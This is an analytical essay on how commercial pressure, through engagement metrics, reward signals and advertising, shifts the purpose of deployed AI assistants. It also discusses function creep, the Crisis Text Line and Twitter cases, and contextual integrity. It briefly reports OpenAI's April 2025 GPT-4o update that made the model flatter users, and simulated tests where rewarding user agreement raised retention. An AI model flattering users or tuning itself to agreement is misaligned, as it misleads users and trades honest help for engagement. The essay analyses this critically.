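# How a deployed AI system's purpose drifts under commercial pressure

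## How an AI assistant is built, measured and paid for

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a product in which a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) replies to whatever people type. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and which has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Companies release these assistants for a purpose that users would recognise, such as answering questions, and then keep changing them. Purpose drift is a change, usually in small steps, in what people and companies actually use a released system for or tune it to achieve. Commercial pressure tends to shift that purpose towards keeping users coming back and selling advertising.

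Suppose a person asks a chatbot which mattress to buy. The person only wants a decent answer, but the company has other uses for the exchange. It can add the text to the training data for the next version of the model, and it can use the text to choose which ad appears under the answer. The exchange also counts as a visit, and if the person comes back the next day, that raises the return rate by which the company judges its product. None of this is improper in itself, and some of it makes later answers better.

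### What happens after release

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, a stage called pre-training. The resulting model is fluent and knows a great deal, but it is a poor assistant until post-training makes it usable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how post-training works for ChatGPT. The company starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A score used this way is called a reward signal.

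An AI assistant is always trained on more than one reward signal, or measure of a good answer. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. How it weights these signals matters as much as which ones it chooses. A company can change its assistant's character by adding one signal or giving another less weight, without changing any feature a user would recognise. OpenAI did this by accident in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made it flatter users. The company withdrew the update within days.

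Such updates are routine. In the year after GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major ones that changed its personality and helpfulness. Each combined smaller changes that staff had often tested separately. Before a launch, the company runs the candidate model through standard sets of test questions, checks it for safety, and has experienced staff chat with it. It then runs an A/B test, which gives different versions to random groups of users and compares what they do. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and patterns of use. A/B tests are very good at showing which version people use more, but they don't detect harms that nobody has thought to measure.

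All of this depends on records of what users type. ChatGPT keeps a log of past conversations, and it can also keep memories, which are details about a user that it carries from one chat to the next. By default, the company can train on the logs of individual users. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, individuals can opt out, which keeps their new conversations out of training, and the company does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. However, if someone who has opted out clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation.

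### Engagement, retention and what they miss

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in messages, sessions or minutes. The number of daily active users is how many different people use it on a given day. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month.

If 1,000 people try a chatbot for the first time on a Monday and 300 of them return on Tuesday, day-1 retention is 30%. If 450 of them return at least once between Tuesday and the following Monday, day-7 retention is 45%. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) uses this cumulative definition. Other teams count only the people who are active on the seventh day itself, which gives a lower figure, so two companies' rates are comparable only if their definitions match. The number of daily active users can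 also mislead, because it can rise even while a chatbot loses most of its newcomers within a week, provided enough new people keep arriving.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Meta's apps. Meta divides engagement into breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods in a test, such as days, in which a user engages at all, averaged over everyone in the group, so someone who engages on two days out of seven contributes 2/7. Depth is the total engagement per user, averaged only over users who engaged at least once. The two measures should be read together, because an update that drove away casual users would raise the average depth among those who remained, even if nobody chatted more than before.

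Meta's tests typically gave each version 10% of traffic and compared results over a week. Seven of the eight models deployed after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Nie and colleagues say openly that raising engagement was the goal. Since Meta built the product for social chat and entertainment, tuning it for engagement is not drift by itself. Their paper is useful mainly because it describes in unusual detail how this tuning is done.

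Future usage figures aren't available during training, so Meta trains separate models, called reward models, to predict what people will prefer or do. Most of the reward came from a model of human raters' preferences. Meta also used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes to help select training examples. These predictions can differ from how users actually respond. The reward model scored Meta's twelfth version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% with actual users.

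A smaller company, Slingshot AI, went further and included return visits among its training signals. Its product, Ash, is a chatbot for mental health support. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to predict 39 measures of user behaviour from a conversation, then tuned the chatbot on a mix of 26 of them, including gaining an insight, agreeing with the chatbot, and returning within one, three or seven days. A return counted only after a gap of at least eight hours, so that one long evening would not count as two visits. Returns come days after any particular reply and give very little information about which reply led to them, so training on returns alone achieved only about half the predicted gain. This was one reason for including the other signals.

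In a three-week A/B test with about 6,700 users in each group, the new version raised day-1 retention by 2.15 percentage points, which is roughly 144 more people, and day-7 retention by 2.60 points. Total minutes of use did not change significantly, and sessions became 19% shorter.

So retention can go up while time spent does not, and a company can give up time spent as a target without giving up engagement. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but that it does watch whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

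A user's return is not always a sign that the assistant was useful, either. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only the user's agreement with the chatbot in simulated conversations, they got 95% of the retention gain predicted for the full mix of rewards. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. These are predictions about simulated people, and the researchers trust them more for ranking options than for estimating the size of the effects.

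Ash is measured by retention mostly for convenience. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on tuning the chatbot's standing instructions, made day-1 retention the main measure because the software logs it automatically. Depression questionnaires would measure more directly whether Ash helps, but they take effort to fill in, and many people drop out. The paper defends the substitute by noting that people who use Ash more also improve more on such a questionnaire. But this is an association, and people who are getting better may be the ones who stay. A stronger defence is that a support tool cannot help somebody who never returns. That is true, but it only justifies a minimum amount of use and does not establish an upper limit.

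### Where the money comes from

OpenAI names four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, fees from developers who build on its models, and advertising. Commissions on purchases are a possible fifth, and these sources do not all reward the same behaviour.

A subscriber pays the same fee however much they use the product, while the company pays for the computing power behind every reply. Light use therefore saves the company money, but people cancel subscriptions they do not use, so the company has an interest in making use a habit. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that as use moves "from novelty to habit" it becomes deeper and more predictable, and that this predictability strengthens the business (PYMNTS, *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*).

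Habitual use does less to satisfy business customers, because the person paying is often not the person using the assistant. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reports that by August 2026 Friar was telling shareholders these customers had turned their attention to "cost per unit of intelligence". A firm that buys this way favors an assistant that finishes the job at low cost. Developers who pay by usage bring in more revenue as they use more, but they also see how much they are spending.

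Advertising gives a company a chance to earn money from every conversation with a free user, whom it would otherwise serve at a loss in the hope of a later subscription. Qiu and Mei (2026) report in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that OpenAI lets advertisers pay per thousand views or per click. It sells the space through a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly what the runner-up offered, adjusted for how well the ad fits the conversation. Ad income therefore grows with the number of users, the number of conversations and the share of those conversations that touch on something to buy. Long sessions increase income only by creating more places for ads.

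A commission is a cut of a sale that the assistant brings about. The company earns it when a user completes a purchase, so it has a reason to prefer products with larger commissions. Qiu and Mei list checkout features from OpenAI, Microsoft and the search company Perplexity, where such fees would naturally apply.

Advertising still makes up a small share of OpenAI's revenue. In August 2026 the company's annual run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $40 billion, and The Next Web put advertising at close to $1 billion of that. Business revenue had just overtaken consumer revenue. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is based on its products reaching 2.75 billion weekly users by then, and works out at about $36 a year per user, including users who never see an ad.

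Other companies have chosen differently. Qiu and Mei report that, as of May 2026, Google was showing ads around and sometimes within the AI summaries in its search engine. Meta said it might use people's conversations with its AI to choose ads elsewhere on its apps, and Anthropic had promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads.

### Contextual and personalised advertising

With contextual advertising, the company picks an ad based on what is on the screen now. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* uses the example of a mattress to explain how a question, together with the user's rough location and device type, can bring up an ad beside the answer. With personalised advertising, the company also uses stored information about the user. If the person asking about a mattress in June had mentioned a bad back in March, a personalised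 system could use that to choose the ad.

Under the rules in OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads can appear on ChatGPT's Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. If a user leaves personalisation on, OpenAI can use past chats, memories and earlier reactions to ads to choose which ads to show. Turning it off doesn't remove ads, but makes them depend on the current chat. In either case, advertisers receive total views and clicks, not the conversation. Because OpenAI itself reuses the chats, a promise never to sell or share them does not prevent this use, even if kept perfectly.

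Contextual ads can still do harm, because a single conversation can contain more about a person than months of web searches. They are also harder to distinguish from personalised ads than the names suggest. If an assistant remembers a user's bad back, it may mention it in today's answer, and the stored fact then becomes part of the current conversation. OpenAI sensibly lists such "personalized model responses" among the signals for personalised ads, but nobody could tell from the ad alone which kind it was.

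### When a boundary has held

A boundary is a promise, review, law or piece of engineering meant to stop a company from putting a feature or its data to another use. A boundary has held if the other use would have been profitable and did not happen. It has failed if the other use happened. It is untested if there was no real pressure on it, or if no outsider can check.

Two of OpenAI's promises about ads are untested for different reasons. The company says its Enterprise accounts will carry no advertising. Any employee of a customer can check this, but OpenAI probably has little temptation to break the promise, because these customers already pay and many would object to ads at work. The company also says it does not optimise for time spent. It has a real temptation to break this promise, since more conversation means more room for ads, but only OpenAI can see the reward weights and test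 results that would show whether it has.

Outsiders cannot easily check answer independence, OpenAI's name for its promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the probability that the assistant recommends a product when a commercial intervention is in place, minus the probability when it is not. Measuring that requires both versions of the system, and outsiders have only the one that the company released. They could put the same questions to an account with ads and one without. This would catch a crude bias in the answers given to the account with ads, but it would miss any change to a model that serves both accounts.

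The rule is a little unfair to an honest company, which may keep its word for years and get no credit. "Untested" is not an accusation, but a leak, a lawsuit or an admission can change an uncheckable promise's status to "failed", while good behaviour cannot change it to "held" unless the company lets someone check. The alternative is to take the company's word, and outsiders often do not know what to ask about. OpenAI, for example, did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle. It had already begun to withdraw the model when it explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal.

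## Function creep: when a system's purpose has changed

When OpenAI added users' ratings to GPT-4o's reward signals in April 2025, it did not say that ChatGPT had a new purpose. Whether the purpose had changed depends on which of four common meanings of "purpose" we use. The stated purpose is what the maker says the system is for. The target is what the maker tunes the system to do well. The use is what people do with it, and the gain is what the operator (whoever runs the system) gets from running it.

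A system's stated purpose and what it actually does can differ from the first day. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, describes software that gave patients health risk scores. The scores were supposed to reflect how much care patients needed, but the software used the cost of their care as a substitute. Because less money goes to the care of Black patients, it rated them as healthier than white patients who were just as sick. This is a serious fault, but it is not drift, because neither the software's purpose nor what it did had changed.

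A system's stated purpose, its target, its use and the company's gain from it can also change one at a time. In April 2025, ChatGPT's target changed but its stated purpose did not. If OpenAI keeps its promise that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers, placing ads beside them changes the company's gain but not the target. When people begin confiding in an assistant they used to ask for recipes, only the use has changed. A company can also rewrite its description of a product without changing the product, sometimes to match what the product already does.

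Purpose drift covers changes in a system's target and in how it is used, including how a company uses its own system's data. The stated purpose matters mainly as the baseline people use to notice a change, and commercial gain is often the reason for the change.

### Koops's definition

The older name for much of this is function creep, a term from surveillance studies and technology law. Hundreds of publications a year use it, but according to *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021), nobody had ever written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". In an example from Kornweitz, an employer installs a system that controls which workers may enter the company's grounds, and later uses it to track attendance or to check whether people are wearing face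 masks.

"Proper activity" means what the system is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it can do. *Function creep*, an entry on a Utrecht digital-ethics site, gives the example of a hammer, which can crush a skull but whose function is to hit nails. The proper activity of the employer's system is to let the right people in. The definition therefore depends on a norm, so somebody has to decide what is proper, and the Utrecht entry rightly treats who decides as the main difficulty.

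A "transformative" change is a change in the kind of use, not the amount. Installing the same system at a second entrance only extends its original use. Using the entry records to dock pay for lateness is transformative, even though the hardware and the data are the same, because the employer now uses an entry system to supervise workers.

A system's purpose can change imperceptibly even when every step is public, as Swedish surveillance law shows. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), by Markus Naarttijärvi, traces the change from a 1973 act that allowed preventive phone tapping of foreigners whom Sweden wanted to deport as suspected terrorists but could not. The act usually applied to no more than three people a year. In the late 1980s a parliamentary committee declared that further exceptions were "out of the question". In 2007 the government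 nevertheless gave the Security Service wider powers of preventive surveillance, citing the old act as proof that they were nothing new. A 2012 law then let agencies obtain historical communications records on the ground that these would be useful, without requiring any specific level of suspicion. Legislators debated each of these laws openly but largely failed to discuss how far the steps had taken them from the starting point.

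The last condition, "contestable", follows from the other two. Koops says function creep differs from innovation because people have not sufficiently acknowledged the change as transformative, so the discussion it called for has not taken place. A change can be contestable and still be justified. As Kornweitz reports, Koops wants operators to assess their systems regularly and, where creep has occurred, either to argue that the change fits what the system is supposed to do or to make it more acceptable.

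Under Koops's definition, a company that announces a drastic change loudly enough has not committed function creep, because everybody could see the change. OpenAI publishes rules for the ads in ChatGPT, so their arrival was visible. The definition fits better with smaller steps that might follow, such as gradually widening the data the company uses to choose ads. Purpose drift is the broader term and includes both kinds of change.

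### Neighbouring ideas

Function creep is a change in a system's purpose, which distinguishes it from three problems with similar names. Feature creep happens when a product accumulates functions until it is bloated. People sometimes use the term interchangeably with function creep, but a note-taking app with too many features may still be for taking notes. Mission drift happens to organisations, as when a charity starts to chase contracts and neglects the people it was founded to help. Its software might not change at all. Model drift happens when a model's predictions get worse because the world no longer resembles its training data. A fraud detector that misses this year's frauds has suffered model drift, but its purpose is still to detect fraud. A system that has undergone function creep may serve its new purpose extremely well.

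Innovation is harder to separate from function creep. *A socio-mathematical definition of innovation* defines innovation as an expansion of a system's dimensions, and treats a change in its parameters as ordinary change. This distinction is a poor guide to whether an AI system's purpose has changed. Giving one reward signal more weight is clearly a change of parameters, yet it can turn a candid assistant into a flatterer, while adding a new dimension, such as the ability to read images, may leave the assistant's purpose unchanged. Koops's test is whether people have recognised the change and had the chance to argue about it, regardless of how large it looks to an engineer.

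Dedyaev (2026) raises a more serious challenge in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, which compares six systems that American states and counties have used in welfare. Dedyaev takes function creep to mean that a system begins to do more than its original job, and argues that this misses changes of direction within the same job. On this account, a welfare system always both supports people and controls them, and the balance can shift towards control while the agency goes on administering benefits as before. To track the balance, Dedyaev looks at who bears the burden when the system wrongly flags somebody. The system leans towards support if the state bears it, and towards control if the recipient does.

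Dedyaev also argues that shifting back from control to support is much harder. Control produces figures that officials can put in a budget, such as money saved and violations found, whereas the benefits of support are crises that never happened. Michigan's MiDAS system for unemployment benefits falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state switched it on with one administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. MiDAS is better evidence that such systems are difficult to reverse than that their purpose drifts gradually, since Michigan built it to detect fraud from the start.

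The criticism applies more to the everyday use of "function creep" than to Koops's wording. Koops introduces it as an "expansion", but the definition requires only a transformative change in proper activity, which can include a change of direction. Dedyaev's point is still very relevant to AI assistants. An assistant tuned ever more closely to bring people back would still answer questions, so anyone looking only for a new function would miss the change in purpose.

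Naarttijärvi adds another kind of change that is easy to overlook, the safeguard rollback, in which the purpose stays the same but the protections around it weaken. In 2008, after a public backlash, Sweden barred its police and Security Service from directing the interception of fibre-optic cables. In 2013 the government let them direct it, provided they received nothing related to ongoing criminal investigations. In 2019 it dropped that condition as impractical and replaced it with a weaker rule. A chatbot company would do the equivalent if it kept a feature unchanged but shortened the list of topics on which it will not show ads.

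### Is creep the normal state of affairs?

Kornweitz, who studies AI ethics and humanitarian ethics, argues that function creep is the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems because people build them to be repurposed. Kornweitz rejects the usual treatment of creep as an exception, which suggests that operators normally have their systems under control and that repurposing is a technical lapse. The purpose from which a system supposedly deviates is also a choice, which powerful people usually make and then present as neutral.

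Data and trained models are easy to reuse for new purposes. *The irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (Carrigan, 2015) quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who finds the reuse of data "all but irresistible" because the same statistical tools serve so many ends. A method for finding customers who are about to switch phone companies can also help to look for terrorists. *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz) reports that companies often reuse data they already hold for personalised advertising and customer profiling, and that such reuse has become central to how they compete. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier) describes a hypothetical case in which medical researchers train a model to detect depression from the speech of volunteer patients. The model would work equally well on job applicants without alteration.

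Kornweitz's argument establishes that reuse is easy, tempting and common, but Koops's definition never required function creep to be rare, just as speeding is still speeding on roads where it is normal. If Kornweitz is right about the frequency, there is more function creep than people thought. The stronger claim, that creep is how "any algorithmic system" operates, needs more support than the flexibility of the technology. A single operator that turned down a willing buyer for a second use would be evidence against it.

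Kornweitz's main example also proves less than it is meant to. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, keeps biometric data on aid recipients in a database called SCOPE. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would take them for American informants. According to the agency, Palantir had no access to the SCOPE data. Kornweitz concludes that a hypothetical function can put people in danger, which is true and important, but the danger here came from what the Syrian government might believe. If a use that nobody has made of a system counts as function creep, then every database qualifies, and the term no longer distinguishes an operator that misused its data from one that did not.

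Kornweitz is most persuasive on who defines the proper purpose. An operator that writes its own baseline can write a generous one, and the people whose data it holds rarely get a say.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American non-profit whose trained volunteers counsel people in crisis by text message. In January 2022 it became widely known that the organisation had shared conversations with a for-profit company, Loris.ai. *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, by the technology scholar and founding board member danah boyd (2022), is the most detailed account of how this came about. It is partly a defence of boyd's own votes, so it is not neutral, but it gives the steps in order, and boyd admits to mistakes.

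The organisation had to store messages from the start, because texters could resume a conversation hours or days later and counsellors had to hand conversations over to one another. Supervisors reviewed conversations to help counsellors improve. The organisation then began to use old conversations to train new counsellors, which boyd recognised as a use beyond the care of the person who wrote them. When more people texted than the volunteers could handle, software analysed the opening messages so that the texters at greatest physical risk got help first. Later the organisation published trends from its data and gave outside researchers restricted access, under contract, to conversations scrubbed of identifying details.

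Crisis Text Line was always short of money. Large technology companies sent people in crisis to the service and often paid little or nothing towards the cost. Its founder, Nancy Lublin, proposed to earn revenue by teaching companies the skills that counsellors learned. The board worried that this would distract the organisation, so it let her set up Loris as a separate company, in which Crisis Text Line kept a significant share and the right to a board seat. The data-sharing agreement was modelled on the one for researchers. Some board members hoped for dividends or a profitable sale of the stake. Another board member, boyd, reports voting in favour because fewer people might need a crisis line if more learned to handle a crisis.

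Loris described its aim as making "customer support more human, empathetic and scalable", according to The Waltonian's *The Crisis Text Line Responds to Scrutiny Over Sharing Data with For-Profit*. That aim is quite different from reducing the need for a suicide hotline.

In June 2020 Crisis Text Line employees raised grave concerns about the organisation, including some about data. The board commissioned three audits, covering privacy and security, data governance, and ethics and bias. It also froze the Loris agreement and postponed a decision until 2022. A forum post in *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff* quotes Crisis Text Line as saying that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. Politico reported on the arrangement on 28 January 2022, and the organisation at first accused it of cherry-picking. Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication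 of Everything* reports that, after a request from the Federal Communications Commission, the organisation ended the agreement on 31 January and asked Loris to delete the data. The same forum post complains that Loris would not delete the models it had already built from the data.

Under Koops's definition, the service's proper activity is clear enough, since it existed to help people in crisis. It is harder to say when that activity was transformed. The most convincing place to draw the line is Loris, when the beneficiaries came to include companies that wanted better customer support. Texters' words had first served somebody else when they were used to train counsellors, but the beneficiary then was the next texter, who wanted the same kind of help from the same service. Research stretched this further, although the board accepted only proposals that it thought would help its mission. WIRED's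 *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* offers a simple test, which is whether a person would have kept texting if the service had replied to their first message by announcing that the conversation would help its for-profit subsidiary build a customer-support tool.

Crisis Text Line's board debated the change and voted on it. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, notes that the organization had disclosed the relationship on its blog in March 2018, almost four years before the scandal. Texters also received a link to a 50-paragraph disclosure, but boyd says nobody in crisis reads such a thing. The information was therefore available, but the people it concerned had no realistic chance of noticing it. The change also resembled what came before. Outside researchers had already been given scrubbed conversations under contract, so giving them to a company under a similar contract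 looked like more of the same.

As soon as the story broke, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argued that commercial use of crisis messages crosses an ethical line no matter how thoroughly they are anonymised (EPIC, 2022). Crisis Text Line had defended itself by quoting EPIC, which in 2018 had called it "a model steward of personal data". *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (The Verge, 2022) reports EPIC's reply that the praise concerned data-sharing for academic research and that it had never carried out a technical review. Crisis Text Line had treated an endorsement of one use as an endorsement of another, the same mistake it made with the messages.

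The case also provides evidence against Kornweitz's stronger claim. By boyd's account, many groups wanted to buy the data outright and insurers were interested too, but the board refused them all. It also refused to automate conversations with texters. These secondary uses had obvious financial appeal, and the organisation was short of money at the time. This evidence relies on an insider's word, so it is weaker than an audited refusal would be. If the account is accurate, though, creep was not simply how the system operated. The board rejected some uses and approved the one that looked most like its mission, and boyd now says that voting for it was wrong.

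### Twitter's security phone numbers

In May 2013 Twitter (now X) began letting users protect their accounts with two-factor authentication, in which the company texts a code to the user's phone at login. That December it began requiring people whose accounts showed suspicious activity to provide a phone number or email address before it would let them back in. From June 2015 it also asked users for a phone number in case they lost their password. One prompt invited them to "Safeguard your account".

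Twitter meanwhile sold advertisers a way to target their existing customers. A shoe shop could upload its customers' email addresses, and Twitter would show the shop's ads to accounts with matching addresses. Advertisers could also import lists from data brokers. Matching by email began in January 2014 and by phone number in September 2014. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), Twitter included phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for security, without adequately telling them, until at least September 2019. It disclosed the practice later that year.

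According to the complaint, about 2 million users gave Twitter a phone number for two-factor authentication, and 37 million gave a number or email address for account recovery. Another 104 million gave one to get back into their accounts, and they had very little choice. Twitter had a strong motive to use these details for advertising, which brought in $2.99 billion of its $3.4 billion in revenue in 2019.

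The government filed its complaint against Twitter and a settlement together on 25 May 2022, and a judge entered the final order the next day. Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, roughly a dollar for each affected user, or about 18 days of its 2019 advertising revenue. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator that had referred the case, said the order would also ban Twitter from profiting from deceptively collected data. Twitter had to notify the affected users, offer security methods that did not need a phone number, and limit its employees' access to personal data. IOL's *Twitter to pay $150 million fine over deceptively collected data* points out that regulators had penalised Facebook for something similar in 2019.

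People often cite this as a textbook case of function creep, and for the system as a whole it is. A security number is meant to show that the person logging in owns the account. Using it to sell shoes is a different kind of purpose, and nothing on the screen disclosed it. But phone matching began in September 2014, the same month the count of 104 million starts, and the count of 37 million starts in June 2015. So around 141 million of the 143 million people handed over their details when advertisers could already match against them. For these users, the purpose did not drift after they agreed to it, but the description they read was already incomplete.

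The government's case rested on deception. Twitter had been under an FTC order since 2011 not to misrepresent how it protected users' contact details, and the complaint accused it of doing so. If Twitter had written "and for advertising" under each prompt, the system's purpose would have changed in the same way, but that accusation would have been much harder to make.

Twitter's chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, said that the company "may have" used the data for advertising "inadvertently", according to the Free Speech Project's *Twitter pays $150 million settlement for breaking privacy rules*. That explanation is convenient, but not absurd. The practice lasted more than five years, and the complaint held that Twitter knew or should have known that its conduct broke the 2011 order. But if a company keeps all its phone numbers together, an advertising tool that searches them will find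 the security numbers unless somebody has excluded them. The change would then be invisible even to the operator. Crisis Text Line's board, by contrast, voted on its arrangement and published it, so a definition of function creep that required either secrecy or the absence of a decision would exclude its case.

### When nothing exceeds the purpose

Both organisations had given a fairly narrow reason for collecting what they later reused. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparably narrow purpose. If its stated purpose is to help people with whatever they ask, then recommending mattresses, offering comfort and arranging purchases are all part of its proper activity, and a shift from one to another does not meet Koops's definition of function creep.

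*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) runs into a similar difficulty when it tries to sort AI systems into kinds. It says their most general function is to simulate how humans process information, but concedes that this is too coarse to identify any particular system. It proposes a narrower formula, in which a system predicts, recognises or generates one thing using another, as its designers intended. This works well for a tool that recognises tumours in scans. But for a chatbot, the formula yields something like "to generate text using a prompt", which fits an honest answer and a paid recommendation equally well.

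The Twitter case suggests that it is better to examine the purpose of each part of a system than the purpose of the whole. Advertising didn't exceed Twitter's overall purpose, since the company depended on it for revenue. The creep was visible only in how Twitter used phone numbers. A chatbot's parts also have narrower purposes than the whole. Its maker offers memory so that users don't have to repeat themselves, and a thumbs-down button so that they can report a bad answer. If the company uses either one to choose ads, that is a second use, however broadly it defines the product's purpose.

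This approach is less helpful with the chat box. People type recipes, legal troubles and medical symptoms into the same field, which has no label giving the purpose of what they type. A company can also describe the parts as vaguely as it describes the whole, which is one reason European law requires "specified, explicit" purposes for personal data. If the operator has stated no definite purpose, the baseline has to come from what people could reasonably expect when they typed. Contextual integrity is a theory of such expectations.

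### When users change the purpose

Suppose people begin to use a general assistant as a therapist, although its maker has not advertised it for this, tuned it for this or added anything. Kornweitz allows for functions that users discover by accident, so on that view the system's functions have grown. The answer is less clear on Koops's definition, which concerns the system's proper activity, because popularity alone does not make a use proper. The use has certainly drifted, but whether the function has crept depends on whether anyone now expects the assistant to do this job well.

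Part of the explanation may be what the political theorist Langdon Winner called reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. An assistant that answers at three in the morning and never seems impatient encourages conversations that nobody planned to have with software, and this stage does not require commercial pressure.

A general assistant's purpose can change soon after people start confiding in it, even if its maker never decides to offer therapy. If those people also return more often, ordinary A/B tests will tend to favour the versions they prefer, and a company that ships the winners will gradually tune its product for them. Slingshot AI set out to build Ash for mental health support and can be judged as a provider of it. The maker of a general assistant could end up with a similar product while still sincerely describing it as a tool for answering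 questions.

The Utrecht entry recommends that every new function get a risk assessment as good as the one the system had at the start. This is sensible when somebody proposes the function, as Lublin did to the board of Crisis Text Line. When users invent the function, there is no proposal to assess, and the operator has to find out from its own records what people are doing. If people use a system as a therapist, though nobody built it to be one, the operator has to analyse some of the most private conversations in the system for a purpose those users never had in mind.

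## Contextual integrity: when a new use breaks the terms of sharing

People who confide in a chatbot have expectations about what will happen to their words, even though few of them have read its maker's statement of purpose. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum based her theory of contextual integrity on expectations of this kind. In her theory, a flow of information respects privacy as long as it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information.

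The theory began with Nissenbaum's attempt, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. Street cameras and shops' loyalty cards, for example, mostly record things that anybody nearby could see. American law offered little basis for objecting, because it treated whatever a person had made available to others as public and let companies do almost anything with it. Nissenbaum argued that every area of life, including the street, has norms about information. In a later example of hers, a company that records and stores what is in your shopping cart affects your privacy differently from ten strangers who glance into it on ten occasions.

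Nissenbaum (2010) argues in *Privacy in Context* that people care most that information "flows appropriately". She denies that privacy is the same as secrecy or a right to control personal information. A patient who tells a doctor about a rash, for example, reveals a secret without losing privacy.

### The five parameters

Nissenbaum calls such a setting a context. Health care, education and friendship are contexts, each with its own roles, activities and purposes. The purposes of health care, for example, include relieving suffering and curing illness. Norms develop within a context over time, and a complete norm describes a flow of information by five parameters. The subject is the person the information is about. The sender passes the information on, and the recipient gets it. The type is the kind of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary. The transmission principle is the condition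 under which the information passes, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal requirement.

Changing one parameter can be enough to make a proper flow of information improper. As Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, a patient may tell a doctor their symptoms in confidence, but the doctor breaches that confidence by repeating them to a stranger, even though the subject and the type of information are the same.

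In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) stress that the sender and recipient are roles, not particular people. If your doctor is also your landlord, she may learn about your illness as your doctor, but she may not use that knowledge to decide whether to renew your lease. If she did, most people would say she had abused your confidence, even though she had told no one else.

### How a new practice can still pass

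Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* sets out the current form of the procedure for judging a new practice. An evaluator identifies the context, describes the new flow by its five parameters, and compares it with the norms that apply. If the flow conforms to the norms, the analysis ends. If it departs from one of them, there is a breach, and if no norm covers it, there is a gap, or "lacuna". Either one calls for a second stage.

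A breach is only presumed to be a violation. In 2004 Nissenbaum argued for a presumption in favour of entrenched norms, so anyone defending the new practice has to justify it. She thinks that old norms often contain accumulated wisdom, but she has also written that they can reflect "the oppressive victories of some interests over others". The evaluator therefore considers who gains and who loses from the new practice, including who gains power, then general values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally whether the practice serves the purposes of the context.

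American doctors, for instance, must report certain diseases to the health authorities. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu cite this flow of information as legitimate because it serves public health, which is one of the purposes of medicine, even though patients may object that they spoke in confidence.

### A symptom and an advertisement

Suppose a person tells a chatbot that they have had burning chest pain after meals for three weeks and asks what it could be. The chatbot suggests heartburn and explains when to see a doctor. The company then uses the person's message to choose an ad for antacids.

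| Parameter | Answering the question | Choosing the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user | The user |
| Recipient | The company, as a source of advice | The same company, as a seller of ad space |
| Type | A symptom | A symptom, or a guess about what the user will buy |
| Transmission principle | To get an answer | To help the company earn money from an ad |

The clearest change is in the transmission principle. The user described the pain on the understanding that the description would help the chatbot answer, and the company has used it on different terms. The recipient is still the company, but in a different role, like the doctor when she acted as a landlord.

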